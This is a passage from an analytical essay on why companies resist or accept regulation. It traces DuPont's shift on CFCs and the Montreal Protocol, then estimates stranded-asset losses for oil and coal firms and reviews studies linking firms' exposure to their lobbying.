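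DuPont was far from supporting a ban. It wanted a transition lasting 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law. The protocol at first required only a 50% cut by the end of the century.

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, an online timeline. On 4 March Heckert refused, writing that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe regard the announcement as less of a turning point than it appears, because managers had decided in 1986 that the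 company's future lay in substitutes.

DuPont changed its mind about the timetable too. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). That year its executives also urged the head of the EPA to speed up the national timetable. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995.

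In the meantime, DuPont had launched a range of refrigerants in January 1991 that worked in both existing and new equipment, so it had something to sell. New measurements had also shown that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. DuPont gave these measurements as its reason, but the timing fits either explanation.

### How a ban could be profitable

By 1986 DuPont's CFC business was worth less than it had been in 1974. The loss of the aerosol market left American producers with more factories than they needed. CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. American producers also lost about 20% of the world market because the United States banned CFC aerosols while most European governments still allowed them.

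The remaining customers were the most likely to need a similar chemical. Between 1976 and 1987, sales of CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 237,000 to 114,000 tonnes a year, while sales for refrigeration and air conditioning rose from 128,000 to 219,000, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). A deodorant manufacturer could switch to a cheap propellant from another supplier, but most refrigerator manufacturers would need a new refrigerant from a company like DuPont.

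The industry was considering two main families of substitutes: HCFCs, which contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Forecasts put their price at five to ten times that of CFC-11 and CFC-12. DuPont could therefore lose 80% of its volume at five times the price, or 90% at ten times, and still take in as much money as before.

The substitutes would also cost more to make. Andersen and colleagues report that in 1987 an expert team convened by the EPA estimated they would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. If that means three to five times a typical CFC price of $1.50 a kilogram, a substitute would cost $4.50 to $7.50 to make. It would sell for $7.50 to $15, so the margin could be anything from zero to about $10 a kilogram. DuPont had reason to hope for a high margin, because each substitute required difficult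 engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most competitors out.

Most customers could afford the higher price. If a refrigerator that sold for hundreds of dollars held half a pound of CFC-12, a tenfold price increase would raise the cost of its refrigerant from 30–40 cents to $3–4. Foam manufacturers were the main exception. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) notes that CFCs made up a large part of costs for them but for almost no other users.

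The owners of existing equipment worried instead that some of it might become useless if CFC supplies ran out. DuPont estimated that more than $135 billion worth of equipment in the United States depended on CFCs. Many users therefore cared more about the speed of the transition than about the price of the new chemicals.

Limits could even make CFCs temporarily more profitable. If a rule holds production below demand, customers bid up the price, while the cost of making each kilogram stays the same. The EPA allocated allowances according to 1986 output, so new producers could not enter the market and bring the price back down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that the EPA projected about $7 billion in profits for the five American producers from the treaty and the resulting shortages. In the loss formula, *V′*, the value of the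 product line under the rule, could therefore exceed *V* until the final phase-out. Congress later took some of the gain with a tax on CFCs.

An analyst told the same newspaper that DuPont's CFC profits were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. The treaty's limits began in 1989, so they can't have caused the rise directly, though customers may have been buying ahead of them.

The substitutes were still risky. DuPont invested more than $500 million in them, most of a year's CFC sales by the estimate above. One promising solvent proved highly toxic to laboratory animals before the company had finished a two-year test. Electronics manufacturers switched from CFC-113 to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a replacement, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

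Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had moved to HFCs. If DuPont's volume had shrunk to 15% of its former level, its revenue would have fallen if the new price were five times the old one and risen if it were ten times, so it is hard to say whether the company came out ahead. DuPont had to base its 1986 change of position on what it expected to happen.

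### Did more dependent producers resist longer?

If companies resist regulation more when a larger share of their revenue is at risk, DuPont's smaller rivals should have held out longer than DuPont did. No comparable revenue percentages were found for these rivals, but their production allowances give some idea of their exposure. Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, had allowances for 58.8 million kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12, about 60% of DuPont's total. At the prices above, these would have brought in $76 million to $103 million a year. Allied-Signal was a much smaller company than DuPont, so CFCs probably made up a larger share of its revenue. Pennwalt, the third-largest producer, was an even smaller company.

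Neither firm resisted for much longer. By August 1988, five months after DuPont's announcement, both had said they would leave the CFC business, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Their statements committed them to little because they gave no dates, but the statements don't suggest that the more dependent firms were more determined to keep making CFCs.

European producers resisted longer. In early 1987 they reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth. According to Andersen and colleagues, the British chemical company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was obstructive even after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. Like DuPont, ICI was a large diversified firm, so heavy dependence on CFCs is unlikely to explain its resistance.

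European producers had more to lose in absolute terms. Aerosols still accounted for 51% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the European Economic Community in 1987, according to McDonald, whereas American producers had lost nearly all of that market in the 1970s. Since aerosol manufacturers could switch to cheap non-CFC propellants, European producers would lose these sales and have little to sell in their place. McDonald notes that European countries could meet the treaty's early targets just by giving up CFC aerosols, which made the treaty easier for their governments but did not help the companies making the CFCs.

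European producers also suspected that DuPont supported limits because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. If they were behind DuPont in developing substitutes, they could also expect to gain less from a replacement. So the absolute stake seems to explain the difference between ICI and DuPont better than the exposure share does, although this is only an inference without figures for ICI's profits.

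The large producers soon followed DuPont into substitutes. ICI announced plans for a plant to make HFC-134a, which DuPont was relying on for refrigeration. The French firm Atochem bought Racon, the smallest American CFC producer but an important maker of HCFC-22. Atochem's parent, Elf Aquitaine, made an offer for Pennwalt. When the EPA later rationed HCFC-22, Atochem's successor Arkema received an allowance of 46.7 million kilograms, DuPont 42.6 million and Allied-Signal's successor Honeywell 37.4 million, according to eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class II controlled substances*. DuPont no longer led in this compound, but the old CFC producers still controlled most of the business. The main losers were small producers that could not make the new chemicals, especially those in developing countries.

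### Science, regulation, patents or profit?

DuPont has always attributed its change of position to science. Glas, who then ran the Freon division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988) that the company's view had evolved with the best available evidence. McFarland told Congress in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007) that DuPont had voluntarily decided to phase out CFCs because of the scientific consensus. The speed of the March 1988 decision supports this account.

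The change in 1986 is harder to attribute to science alone. DuPont still thought that the uncertainties were large and might take decades to resolve, but after years of treating them as a reason to wait, it now treated them as a reason for limits. Admittedly, DuPont had based its earlier argument on the assumption that CFC output was not growing, and by 1986 it was. But ICI and Atochem had access to the same research and did not change their positions at the same time, so something else must explain why DuPont moved first.

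One difference was the threat of American regulation. EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already experienced American restrictions on CFCs that most of Europe did not match. A treaty would bind its European competitors too, but DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that those competitors would gain no advantage. These concerns explain the timing in 1986 and the preference for an international agreement, but they explain less well why DuPont asked for a faster American timetable in 1991.

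Patents are a weaker explanation. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The company had introduced CFCs in the 1930s, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the basic ones would have expired long before 1974. Their expiry helps explain why margins were thin, but not why DuPont changed its position in 1986. Some people who rejected ozone science claimed that CFC producers had invented the whole problem to sell substitutes, which is hard to reconcile with the years DuPont spent disputing the science.

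The expected profit from substitutes is a better explanation, but it does not seem sufficient on its own. Glas spoke openly of the "tremendous market potential" in replacing regulated CFCs. Yet DuPont had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, and instead of asking for a ban then, it stopped researching them.

The likely reason is that there was no prospect of a worldwide rule in the early 1980s. If only the United States had restricted CFCs, DuPont would have been selling an expensive substitute at home while European companies went on selling cheap CFCs everywhere else. The substitutes became a good investment only once governments seemed likely to restrict CFCs in all the major markets, a threat the ozone hole made credible.

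### What a small share cannot explain

DuPont's exposure share was small throughout, yet the company opposed further rules from 1974 until 1986, so a small share was not enough to make it accept regulation. Around the time it bought Conoco, which made the share even smaller, DuPont helped organise the Alliance and abandoned its work on substitutes. There was no comparable fall in the share before the company changed its position in 1986.

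The absolute size of the stake explains the resistance more easily. A business with sales of hundreds of millions of dollars was worth defending, whatever else DuPont sold. The company also needed regulators' goodwill, because the EPA had power over many of its other products, but this did not keep it quiet. That need may have affected DuPont's methods, since the company often worked through trade associations and in 1986 waited for the Alliance to announce its new position first.

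By 1986 CFCs were less profitable and substitutes more promising, so producers stood to lose less money from regulation and may even have stood to gain. DuPont also had less hope of avoiding regulation altogether. If it expected, for example, to lose $300 million under a strict American law and $100 million under a treaty, it would support the treaty even if it preferred no rule at all. A firm's lobbying position therefore depends on what it expects to happen if the proposed rule fails, which the exposure share does not measure.

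CFCs' small share of their makers' business may still have made the change easier. DuPont could spend $500 million on substitutes that might fail their safety tests without endangering the company, and managers in its Freon division could hope for jobs elsewhere in the company. A firm that made only CFCs might not have been able to spend that much on uncertain products. The history of CFCs is a poor test of this idea because all the leading producers had other businesses.

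DuPont's position on HCFCs changed in a similar way. It planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and when environmental groups called for a ban on many of them in 1990, it told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway. By 2007 alternatives existed for almost every use of HCFCs, and DuPont, which sold several of these alternatives, was urging governments to phase out HCFCs faster.

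## How much do oil and coal companies stand to lose?

A policy strict enough to end the burning of fossil fuels would take away most of what an oil or coal company sells. The CFC ban, by comparison, threatened perhaps 2% of DuPont's revenue. Oil and coal companies' financial losses are harder to estimate because they depend on how soon the restrictions come and what investors already expect.

### From a carbon budget to unburnable reserves

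The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, of which 38.2 billion come from fossil sources and the rest from deforestation and other changes in land use. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years.

The budget for 2°C is much larger. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) puts it at 1,055 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for a 50% chance of staying within that limit. Subtracting 2026 emissions leaves about 1,010 billion.

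Burning all the world's reserves of oil, gas and coal would release about 3,450 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Reserves are known deposits that someone could profitably extract with existing technology. At the end of 2020, according to BP's annual statistics, they amounted to about 1,730 billion barrels of oil, 188 trillion cubic metres of gas and 1,070 billion tonnes of coal. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a thousand cubic metres of gas 1.9 tonnes, and an average tonne of coal 2.2 tonnes. About 740 billion tonnes of the total would therefore come from oil, 360 billion from gas and 2,350 billion from coal.

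*unburnable share = 1 − (carbon budget ÷ carbon dioxide in reserves)*

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | 150 | 1,010 |
| Unburnable share of all reserves | 96% | 71% |
| Unburnable share of oil and gas reserves, if nobody burned any more coal | 86% | 8% |

The last row suggests that oil and coal companies don't have quite the same interests. Under a 2°C limit, nearly all the oil and gas could be burned if the world stopped burning coal immediately. An oil and gas company might therefore tolerate a policy aimed mainly at coal, and might even gain from it if power stations switched to gas. Under a 1.5°C limit, little of the coal, oil or gas could be burned.

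These percentages are rough, and they understate the unburnable share because they allot the whole carbon budget to fossil fuels and none to deforestation. The budget also depends on what odds of staying below the temperature limit one accepts. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* uses another team's estimates, which start from 2026 and allow 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, they allow only 30 billion, less than one year's emissions. Larger or smaller cuts in methane and other pollutants could move the budget by about 200 billion tonnes in either direction, which is more than the entire 1.5°C budget.

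Scientists also revise their estimates of the carbon budget. The Global Carbon Project's previous figure for 1.5°C was 170 billion tonnes, so its estimate fell by only 20 billion in a year when the world emitted more than 40 billion. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could enlarge the budget, but in a year new removal technologies offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions.

No authority enforces the carbon budget. The calculation gives the share of reserves that must stay in the ground for the world to meet a climate target, but an oil company that expects governments to miss the target has no reason to write off 96% of its reserves.

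### Why unburnable carbon is not the same as lost value

Even if governments enforced the budget, companies would not lose 96% of their value, partly because much of the unburnable fuel would have stayed in the ground for decades anyway. At 2020 rates of production, the world's oil reserves would last a little over 50 years and its coal reserves nearly 140.

Investors value distant profits much less than profits now. At a discount rate of 6% a year, $20 of profit is worth $8.35 today if it arrives in 15 years and only $1.94 if it arrives in 40. Suppose a company owns enough oil to earn $1 billion a year for 50 years. Those profits are worth $15.8 billion today, and the first 15 years account for $9.7 billion of that. If a ban took effect after 15 years, 70% of the oil would be stranded, but the company would lose only 38% of its value.

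Listed companies usually report much smaller reserves relative to their output. At the end of 2024, ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, had proved reserves (those it is reasonably certain it can extract profitably) of about 19.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent. It was producing about 4.3 million barrels a day, so they would last less than 13 years. A ban 15 years away would barely affect these reserves, but it would reduce the value of fields that the company hopes to find, buy or develop later.

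A company's loss also depends on how much it has already spent. Suppose an oil field costs $8 billion to develop and would then produce profits worth $10 billion. Before development, the right to the field is worth $2 billion, so the owner loses only that much if the government bans drilling. If the owner has already spent the $8 billion, it loses $10 billion, less whatever it can get for the equipment.

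An oil company will keep a field running at prices too low to justify developing it. Suppose a new field needs a price of $60 a barrel to be worth developing, but costs only $25 a barrel to run. If climate policy pushed the price down to $40, the company's sales would hardly change at first, but it would earn $20 a barrel less than it had planned. A company can therefore lose a great deal of value without extracting any less oil.

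Coal accounts for about two-thirds of the carbon in reserves, but a much smaller share of the potential revenue. At $100 a tonne, coal brings in about $45 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it releases, while oil at $70 a barrel brings in about $163. Policy that keeps a given amount of carbon in the ground will therefore usually cost the owners less if the carbon is in coal rather than oil.

However, coal is more vulnerable to a carbon tax. A tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add $110 to the cost of using a $100 tonne of coal, and about $21 to the cost of using a $70 barrel of oil. So oil companies may have more money at stake in total, while coal companies have a larger share of their value at stake.

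Producers' losses also depend on the kind of policy. A fuel tax reduces demand, which tends to lower the price producers receive, while a limit on production tends to raise it, as the American limits on CFCs did. Some fossil fuel producers could therefore gain from a production limit if it fell mainly on their competitors.

### Who would bear the losses?

Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2021) estimated the losses field by field in *Stranded Fossil-Fuel Assets Translate into Major Losses for Investors in Advanced Economies*. They used data on 43,439 oil and gas production sites, including each site's production costs. They projected demand and prices with a model of the world economy, energy technology and climate, and assigned that demand to the sites with the lowest costs.

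Semieniuk and colleagues ran the model once with the policies investors were assumed to expect and again with stricter policies. The loss at each site was the difference in profits between the two runs over the next 15 years, discounted at 6% a year. They call a shift from one set of expectations to another a realignment.

| Realignment | Warming implied by the original expectations | Warming implied by the new expectations | Loss |
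|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2.6°C | 2°C | $458 billion |
| Medium | 3.5°C | 2°C | $1.4 trillion |
| Severe | 3.5°C | 1.5°C | $2.3 trillion |

The benign and medium cases end with the same policies, those needed for the European Union and East Asia to meet their net-zero targets. The loss is three times as large in the medium case only because investors initially expect much more demand for oil and gas. Shareholders therefore have less left to lose if share prices already reflect some climate policy.

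The $1.4 trillion figure is seriously uncertain because its starting point assumes continued growth in all fossil fuel markets, which Semieniuk and colleagues say their model could not produce under any realistic assumptions. They chose it to represent investors who still believe in indefinite growth, but acknowledge that nobody can tell how many investors do. The lower, "benign" figure may be closer to the truth if most investors had already noticed the spread of solar power and electric cars.

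In the medium case, sites in the United States and Russia lose about $300 billion each, and those in China and Canada about $100 billion each. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Iran have enormous reserves but each lose less than $50 billion, because their oil is cheap to produce and still sells in a shrinking market.

The study then traced the losses through a network of 1.8 million companies. It assigned each site's loss to the oil companies that owned the site, passed the loss on to their shareholders, including banks and fund managers, and then to those shareholders' own shareholders, until the loss reached governments and individuals.

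Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, account for 36% of the losses in the study. Companies with headquarters in the OECD account for almost 50%, since many of them own fields abroad. British companies' losses are nine times those of sites in Britain. Tracing the losses to the ultimate corporate owners raises the OECD's share to 55%.

Listed oil and gas companies book about $1.0 trillion of the $1.4 trillion in losses. Among the final owners, governments lose $484 billion, or 34%, mostly through state oil companies outside the OECD. Private individuals bear more than half of the losses, as shareholders or through funds. Pension funds directly bear $90 billion, and retirement savers bear an unknown further amount through asset managers.

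Lenders also bear some of the loss. At 239 companies, the losses exceed shareholders' equity, by a total of $129 billion. These companies could keep operating while they had enough cash to pay their bills, but if they failed, their lenders would recover less. Their shareholders' exposure share is 100%, and part of any benefit from successful lobbying would go to banks and bondholders.

Semieniuk and colleagues conclude that investors in rich countries bear major responsibility for fossil fuel producers' resistance to climate policy. They show that these investors have a lot of money at stake, but they did not examine whether the investors lobby or ask companies to do so. Someone with 3% of her pension in oil shares has little reason to campaign against a carbon tax, and other companies in the same fund might benefit from one.

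A government that owns an oil company can see what a climate treaty would cost it without being lobbied. It can oppose the treaty in the negotiations, and that opposition won't appear in records of corporate lobbying.

### Why do the totals differ?

In 2025 the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association, a trade body for investors, put the value at risk at $2.28 trillion by 2040. That is almost the same as the severe estimate of $2.3 trillion, but this could easily be a coincidence.

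A total for losses "by 2040" may be much larger than their value in today's money. At a discount rate of 6%, a loss to investors of $2.28 trillion in 2040 would be equivalent to losing about $950 billion in 2025. The equivalent would be larger if the losses came earlier.

Estimates also differ in what they count. The $1.4 trillion covers only oil and gas production, not coal mines, refineries, petrol stations or power plants, so it is too low for the whole fossil fuel economy. It also excludes profits after the first 15 years, which would be more than a third of the value in the earlier example of a company with 50 years of oil.

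The total loss and who bears it both depend on how OPEC producers are assumed to respond to falling demand. In most of Semieniuk and colleagues' scenarios, these low-cost producers sell as much as they can. In another version of the medium case, they restrict sales to keep their market share. This increases the total loss, because each barrel left in the ground in the Middle East would have been unusually profitable. American shale and Canadian tar sands producers gain from the reduced competition, but some large Western oil companies lose more because they have contracts in the low-cost fields where production is cut.

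An industry-wide total of potential losses is a poor guide to what any one company will want. Two oil companies of the same size could disagree about a policy because one has expensive wells in Canada and the other has a share of cheap ones in the Gulf.

### An oil major and a coal company

ExxonMobil is a diversified firm in the sense that it makes plastics and lubricants as well as fuel. In 2024 it earned $33.7 billion. Its four divisions earned $35.1 billion between them before central costs:

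| Division | 2024 earnings | Share of the four divisions' total |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas production | $25.4 billion | 72% |
| Fuels and refining | $4.0 billion | 12% |
| Chemicals | $2.6 billion | 7% |
| Lubricants and other specialty products | $3.1 billion | 9% |

About 84% of the company's profit came from producing and refining oil and gas, most of which customers burn. Its chemicals and specialty products are also made from oil and gas, but a rule against burning fuel would not necessarily stop people from making plastic. Most of the company's $453 billion of assets were also in oil and gas production.

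Peabody, the largest American coal company, had revenue of about $4.2 billion in 2024, almost all of it from coal. It earned about $370 million, while ExxonMobil's profit was roughly ninety times as large. Some of Peabody's coal goes to steelmakers, who have fewer alternatives to coal than power stations. A rule that applied only to electricity would not cover that part of the business.

These figures allow a rough estimate of each company's exposure share if we assume that a rule stopped all sales of fossil fuels for burning, that profits would otherwise have stayed the same forever, and that neither company could redeploy anything. For simplicity, we also count all of Peabody's coal as fuel.

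| | Ban takes effect now | Ban takes effect in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 84% | 35% |
| Peabody | about 100% | 42% |

The 15-year figures are lower because, at a 6% discount rate, profits after year 15 make up only 42% of the value of a permanent stream. At 10%, they would make up 24%, and ExxonMobil's exposure share would be 20%. These figures are illustrations, not valuations, because real profits will not stay level and investors may already expect demand to fall.

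Even ExxonMobil's 20% is about ten times CFCs' share of DuPont's revenue. By this measure, an oil major with a chemicals business is much closer to a coal company than to DuPont. ExxonMobil and Peabody differ far more in the absolute amount at stake than in exposure share. If the absolute amount determines lobbying intensity, ExxonMobil should spend many times as much as Peabody. If exposure share determines it, Peabody should lobby slightly more relative to its size.

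### What could the companies put to another use?

An oil field or coal seam has no second use of comparable value. A company can sometimes store carbon dioxide in an empty oil or gas field if someone pays for it, but the payment is unlikely to match what the oil was worth. Land at a closed coal mine can also be reused. In 2022 Peabody formed a joint venture to develop solar farms and batteries on former mining land. Such projects recover some value, but solar developers have plenty of other land to choose from, which limits what the mine land is worth.

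Some equipment is easier to convert. TotalEnergies turned its La Mède refinery in France into a biofuel plant. In 2023 ExxonMobil paid $4.9 billion for Denbury, which owned a large network of carbon dioxide pipelines. Denbury had used the carbon dioxide to push more oil out of old fields, but the same pipes can carry captured carbon dioxide to permanent storage. Ordinary natural gas pipelines are harder to convert because hydrogen can make some steels brittle, and carbon dioxide usually travels at higher pressure than the pipes were built for.

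Trading desks are probably the easiest part of an oil company to redeploy. The people who buy, ship and hedge oil and gas can also trade electricity and emission permits, and several European oil companies already do this on a large scale. But a desk loses an advantage in the move if its profits depend on information from the company's own wells and refineries.

Engineering skills are also useful in other industries. The Norwegian oil company Equinor used its experience with offshore platforms to build a floating wind farm off Scotland, and drilling engineers can work on geothermal wells. But if a drilling engineer leaves for a geothermal firm, she keeps much of her earning power, and her former employer's shareholders no longer profit from her skills. Such skills reduce shareholders' losses only if the company itself can build a profitable business around them.

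The bankruptcy appraisals described earlier also suggest that oil companies could redeploy more of their assets, since their equipment kept about twice as much of its book value as coal companies' equipment did. However, much of the value of both oil and coal companies lies in the fuel they expect to sell, and converting a refinery or retraining staff would recover little of that value.

### What did exposed companies do with their investment?

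A company that expects strict climate policy may invest less in oil and coal, since new projects might not have time to pay off. Or it may invest more, to extract and sell as much as possible before the policy takes effect. Economists call the second possibility the green paradox, because a policy meant to reduce emissions would increase them in the short term.

In the European Central Bank working paper *Burn now or never?*, Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues looked for these effects after the 2015 Paris Agreement. Their data covered about a hundred listed fossil fuel companies a year from 2010 to 2021, which together earned three-quarters of the revenue of all listed fossil fuel firms. They split the companies into two groups by how much managers and analysts had discussed climate change in earnings calls before the agreement, using a measure developed by Sautner and colleagues.

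After the agreement, investment by the more exposed companies was 30–40% higher relative to the less exposed ones. The increase came mainly from companies that invested only in extracting fossil fuels. The more exposed companies' emissions also rose relative to the others', and there was no sign that they were using the money to move into renewable energy or make production cleaner.

Company size could explain the result, because the more exposed companies were larger and large companies may have coped better with the fall in oil prices around the same time. But Adolfsen and colleagues found similar results after allowing for size and sensitivity to oil prices, and the two groups' investment had followed similar trends before 2015. The effect was stronger in Europe, where companies had more reason to expect strict policy, and it did not appear in other industries.

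The exposure measure is still weak because the combined score mixes possible losses with possible gains. The study shows that companies where people talked more about climate change invested relatively more in fossil fuels, but it is less certain that fear of stranded assets was the reason.

Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti reached a different conclusion in a 2023 paper for the International Monetary Fund, attributing a 6.5% fall in investment to climate policy. They compared fossil fuel companies with companies in other industries. Adolfsen and colleagues object that cheap oil hurt the fossil fuel companies and helped the others by lowering their energy costs. Some of the apparent effect of climate policy could therefore be due to the oil price.

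The two papers disagree about why companies changed their investment, but both patterns could exist at once. Suppose every fossil fuel company used to invest $100 million a year. If the less exposed ones cut this to $65 million and the more exposed ones to $87 million, the more exposed companies would be investing 34% more than the others, even though investment across the industry had fallen. The European study is better suited to showing which fossil fuel companies held back least, while the IMF study examines whether the industry held back at all.

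The theoretical evidence is also inconclusive. Modelling by Bauer and colleagues (2018), reviewed in the European study, suggested that the prospect of climate policy would usually reduce emissions before the policy took effect, but that the green paradox became more important when policies were weak or more than ten years away. The Paris Agreement set long-term goals and left each government to decide how to meet them, so companies may reasonably have thought they had time to profit from new wells.

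A company that responds to the distant threat of a climate policy by drilling turns money it could have spent elsewhere into sunk capital. In the earlier example, developing the $8 billion field made a ban up to five times as costly for its owner. Announcing a climate policy long before enforcing it could therefore give some companies more reason to fight it when enforcement begins.

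## Does exposure predict lobbying across many firms?

Studies covering hundreds or thousands of companies find that more exposed firms lobby more. Heavy emitters also tend to oppose climate policy, while firms with many green patents tend to support it. But researchers have mostly measured exposure by emissions, fixed assets or what managers talk about, rather than by how much money a firm would lose. They have also often had to guess which side a firm was on.

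### Subsidies and tariffs

The most direct tests of asset specificity concern firms that ask a government for help, such as a subsidy, because the request shows the firm's stance.

In the 1980s the Norwegian government had oil money to spend on subsidies. A firm that was losing to competitors could ask for a subsidy or move into a new activity. Alt and colleagues expected firms with specific assets to ask more often, because moving would cost them more. They studied joint contacting, in which managers and workers' representatives both approached Parliament and the government on the firm's behalf. Firms did this more often if they had high R&D intensity or if their workers would have struggled to move to other jobs. Differences in firm size and exports did not explain the pattern.

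The finding about jobs is probably the better evidence for specificity. A firm with a large research budget may ask for subsidies simply because governments like to pay for research. The link with immobile jobs is harder to explain away, although some of these firms may have been in remote towns that politicians wanted to support anyway.

Egerod and Justesen studied antidumping duties, which are temporary tariffs on foreign companies that sell a product more cheaply abroad than at home. A domestic firm has to petition for the duty, and the government can aim it at a single foreign competitor. Egerod and Justesen matched petitions in nineteen jurisdictions with the petitioners' accounts and measured asset specificity by the ratio of fixed to total assets.

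Egerod and Justesen had complete data for 1,030 observations, about a fifth of the total. Governments granted protection in 84% of these cases, and the duties averaged 44% of the sales price. The study compared firms that wanted protection for the same product, and controlled for revenue, assets, taxes, capital, country and year. Fixed assets made up 69% of total assets for a firm at the 75th percentile, compared with 46% at the 25th. The estimates imply that this difference raised the chance of protection by about 2.8 percentage points, leaving aside any effect of one firm's protection on another's. They also imply that it raised the duty by about a tenth, so that a 40% duty would become 44%, but this result was only weakly significant.

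Without a control for the product, the effect on the chance of protection was 6.7 percentage points. More than half of the association therefore seems to come from differences between products. Steelmakers, for example, might have both a lot of fixed assets and a long history of protection.

Firms with specific assets were somewhat more successful when they petitioned, but every firm in the sample had petitioned, so the results don't show whether such firms are more likely to lobby. Their greater success could be due to lobbying harder. But officials must also decide whether imports have injured the petitioner, and a firm that can't easily switch products may have suffered a worse injury, so it could win more protection with no extra effort.

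Among makers of the same product, the asset specificity of a firm's competitors predicted how many other firms were petitioning at the same time, but the firm's own specificity did not. Egerod and Justesen suggest that a firm may seek protection because less mobile competitors are already seeking it. If so, firms with specific assets could prompt firms with less to lose to lobby too.

Both studies examine firms seeking benefits, and neither tests resistance to a rule. The second also relies on a ratio that Kermani and Ma found was unrelated to resale values across industries.

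### Who lobbies on climate policy, and how much?

In June 2009, the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions through a national market in emission permits. The Senate never took it up. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) examines 1,141 firms between 2006 and 2009. Each of its 3,194 observations covers one firm in one year, and firms lobbied on climate change in 460 of them (14%).

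Firms with higher emissions were more likely to lobby on climate. Among the firms that lobbied, spending was lowest at emissions of about 800,000 tonnes a year and higher on either side of that level. The fitted curve implies that an otherwise similar firm with ten times those emissions, or a tenth of them, would spend about $1.6 million more a year.

Delmas and colleagues conclude that the cleanest and dirtiest firms both have a reason to lobby, since a rule that raises costs for dirty firms gives clean ones an advantage. Their main example is Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. It spent about $27 million on lobbying in 2008, nearly as much as ExxonMobil's $29 million, although it emitted 4.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to ExxonMobil's 306 million. PG&E supported a market in emission permits. In 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, because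 the Chamber so strongly opposed limits on carbon.

The evidence about clean firms is thinner than this conclusion suggests, because it depends on relatively few firms. PG&E's emissions were five times the level at which predicted spending was lowest, so it was on the high-emission side of the curve. In eleven of the eighteen sectors, every firm that lobbied on climate emitted more than 800,000 tonnes. Those sectors supply 348 of the 460 observations, which leaves at most 112 for the low-emission side. Delmas and colleagues did find the same shape in the five most polluting sectors, and again when they followed the same firms over time, so it may well be real.

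Their measure also exaggerates climate lobbying, because it counts all the spending in any lobbying report that mentioned climate change. If a company spent $5 million lobbying on taxes, trade, defence and one climate bill, and put it all in one report, the full $5 million would count as climate lobbying. The exaggeration is greatest for diversified firms, which lobby on many subjects. General Electric ($26 million) and Boeing ($17 million) were among the top five climate lobbyists of 2009 by this measure, although neither was an especially large emitter.

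Emissions also don't show what managers expect from climate policy. In *Climate exposure drives firm political behavior*, Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer instead used the earnings-call measure developed by Sautner and colleagues, which separates talk about opportunities, regulation and physical damage. They linked it to federal lobbying by more than 11,000 listed firms. Firms more exposed to opportunities or regulation than others in their industry were substantially more likely to lobby on climate, and spent more when they did. Exposure to physical damage, such as floods, rarely led to lobbying.

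In a 2023 draft, Baehr and colleagues estimated the size of these effects using data on 2,215 firms from 2002 to 2020. They compared firms in the same industry and year, and controlled for profits, assets, total lobbying and whether the firm had its headquarters in the United States. An increase of one standard deviation (roughly a typical firm's distance from the average) in talk about opportunities raised the odds of lobbying by 61%. The same increase raised the odds by 60% for talk about regulation and by 20% for talk about physical damage. If a firm had a 10% chance of lobbying, that much more talk about either opportunities or regulation would raise it to about 15%.

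Firms that talk a lot about climate might be more political in general, so Baehr and colleagues tested whether climate talk also predicted lobbying on other subjects. It did not predict lobbying about guns, the media, the currency or tariffs, but it did predict lobbying about cars, roads and taxes, which often bear on climate policy. This makes it more likely that concern about climate policy explains the result. However, their definition of climate lobbying was broad. It covered everything that firms filed under clean air and water, energy, the environment or fuel, including lobbying about drinking water.

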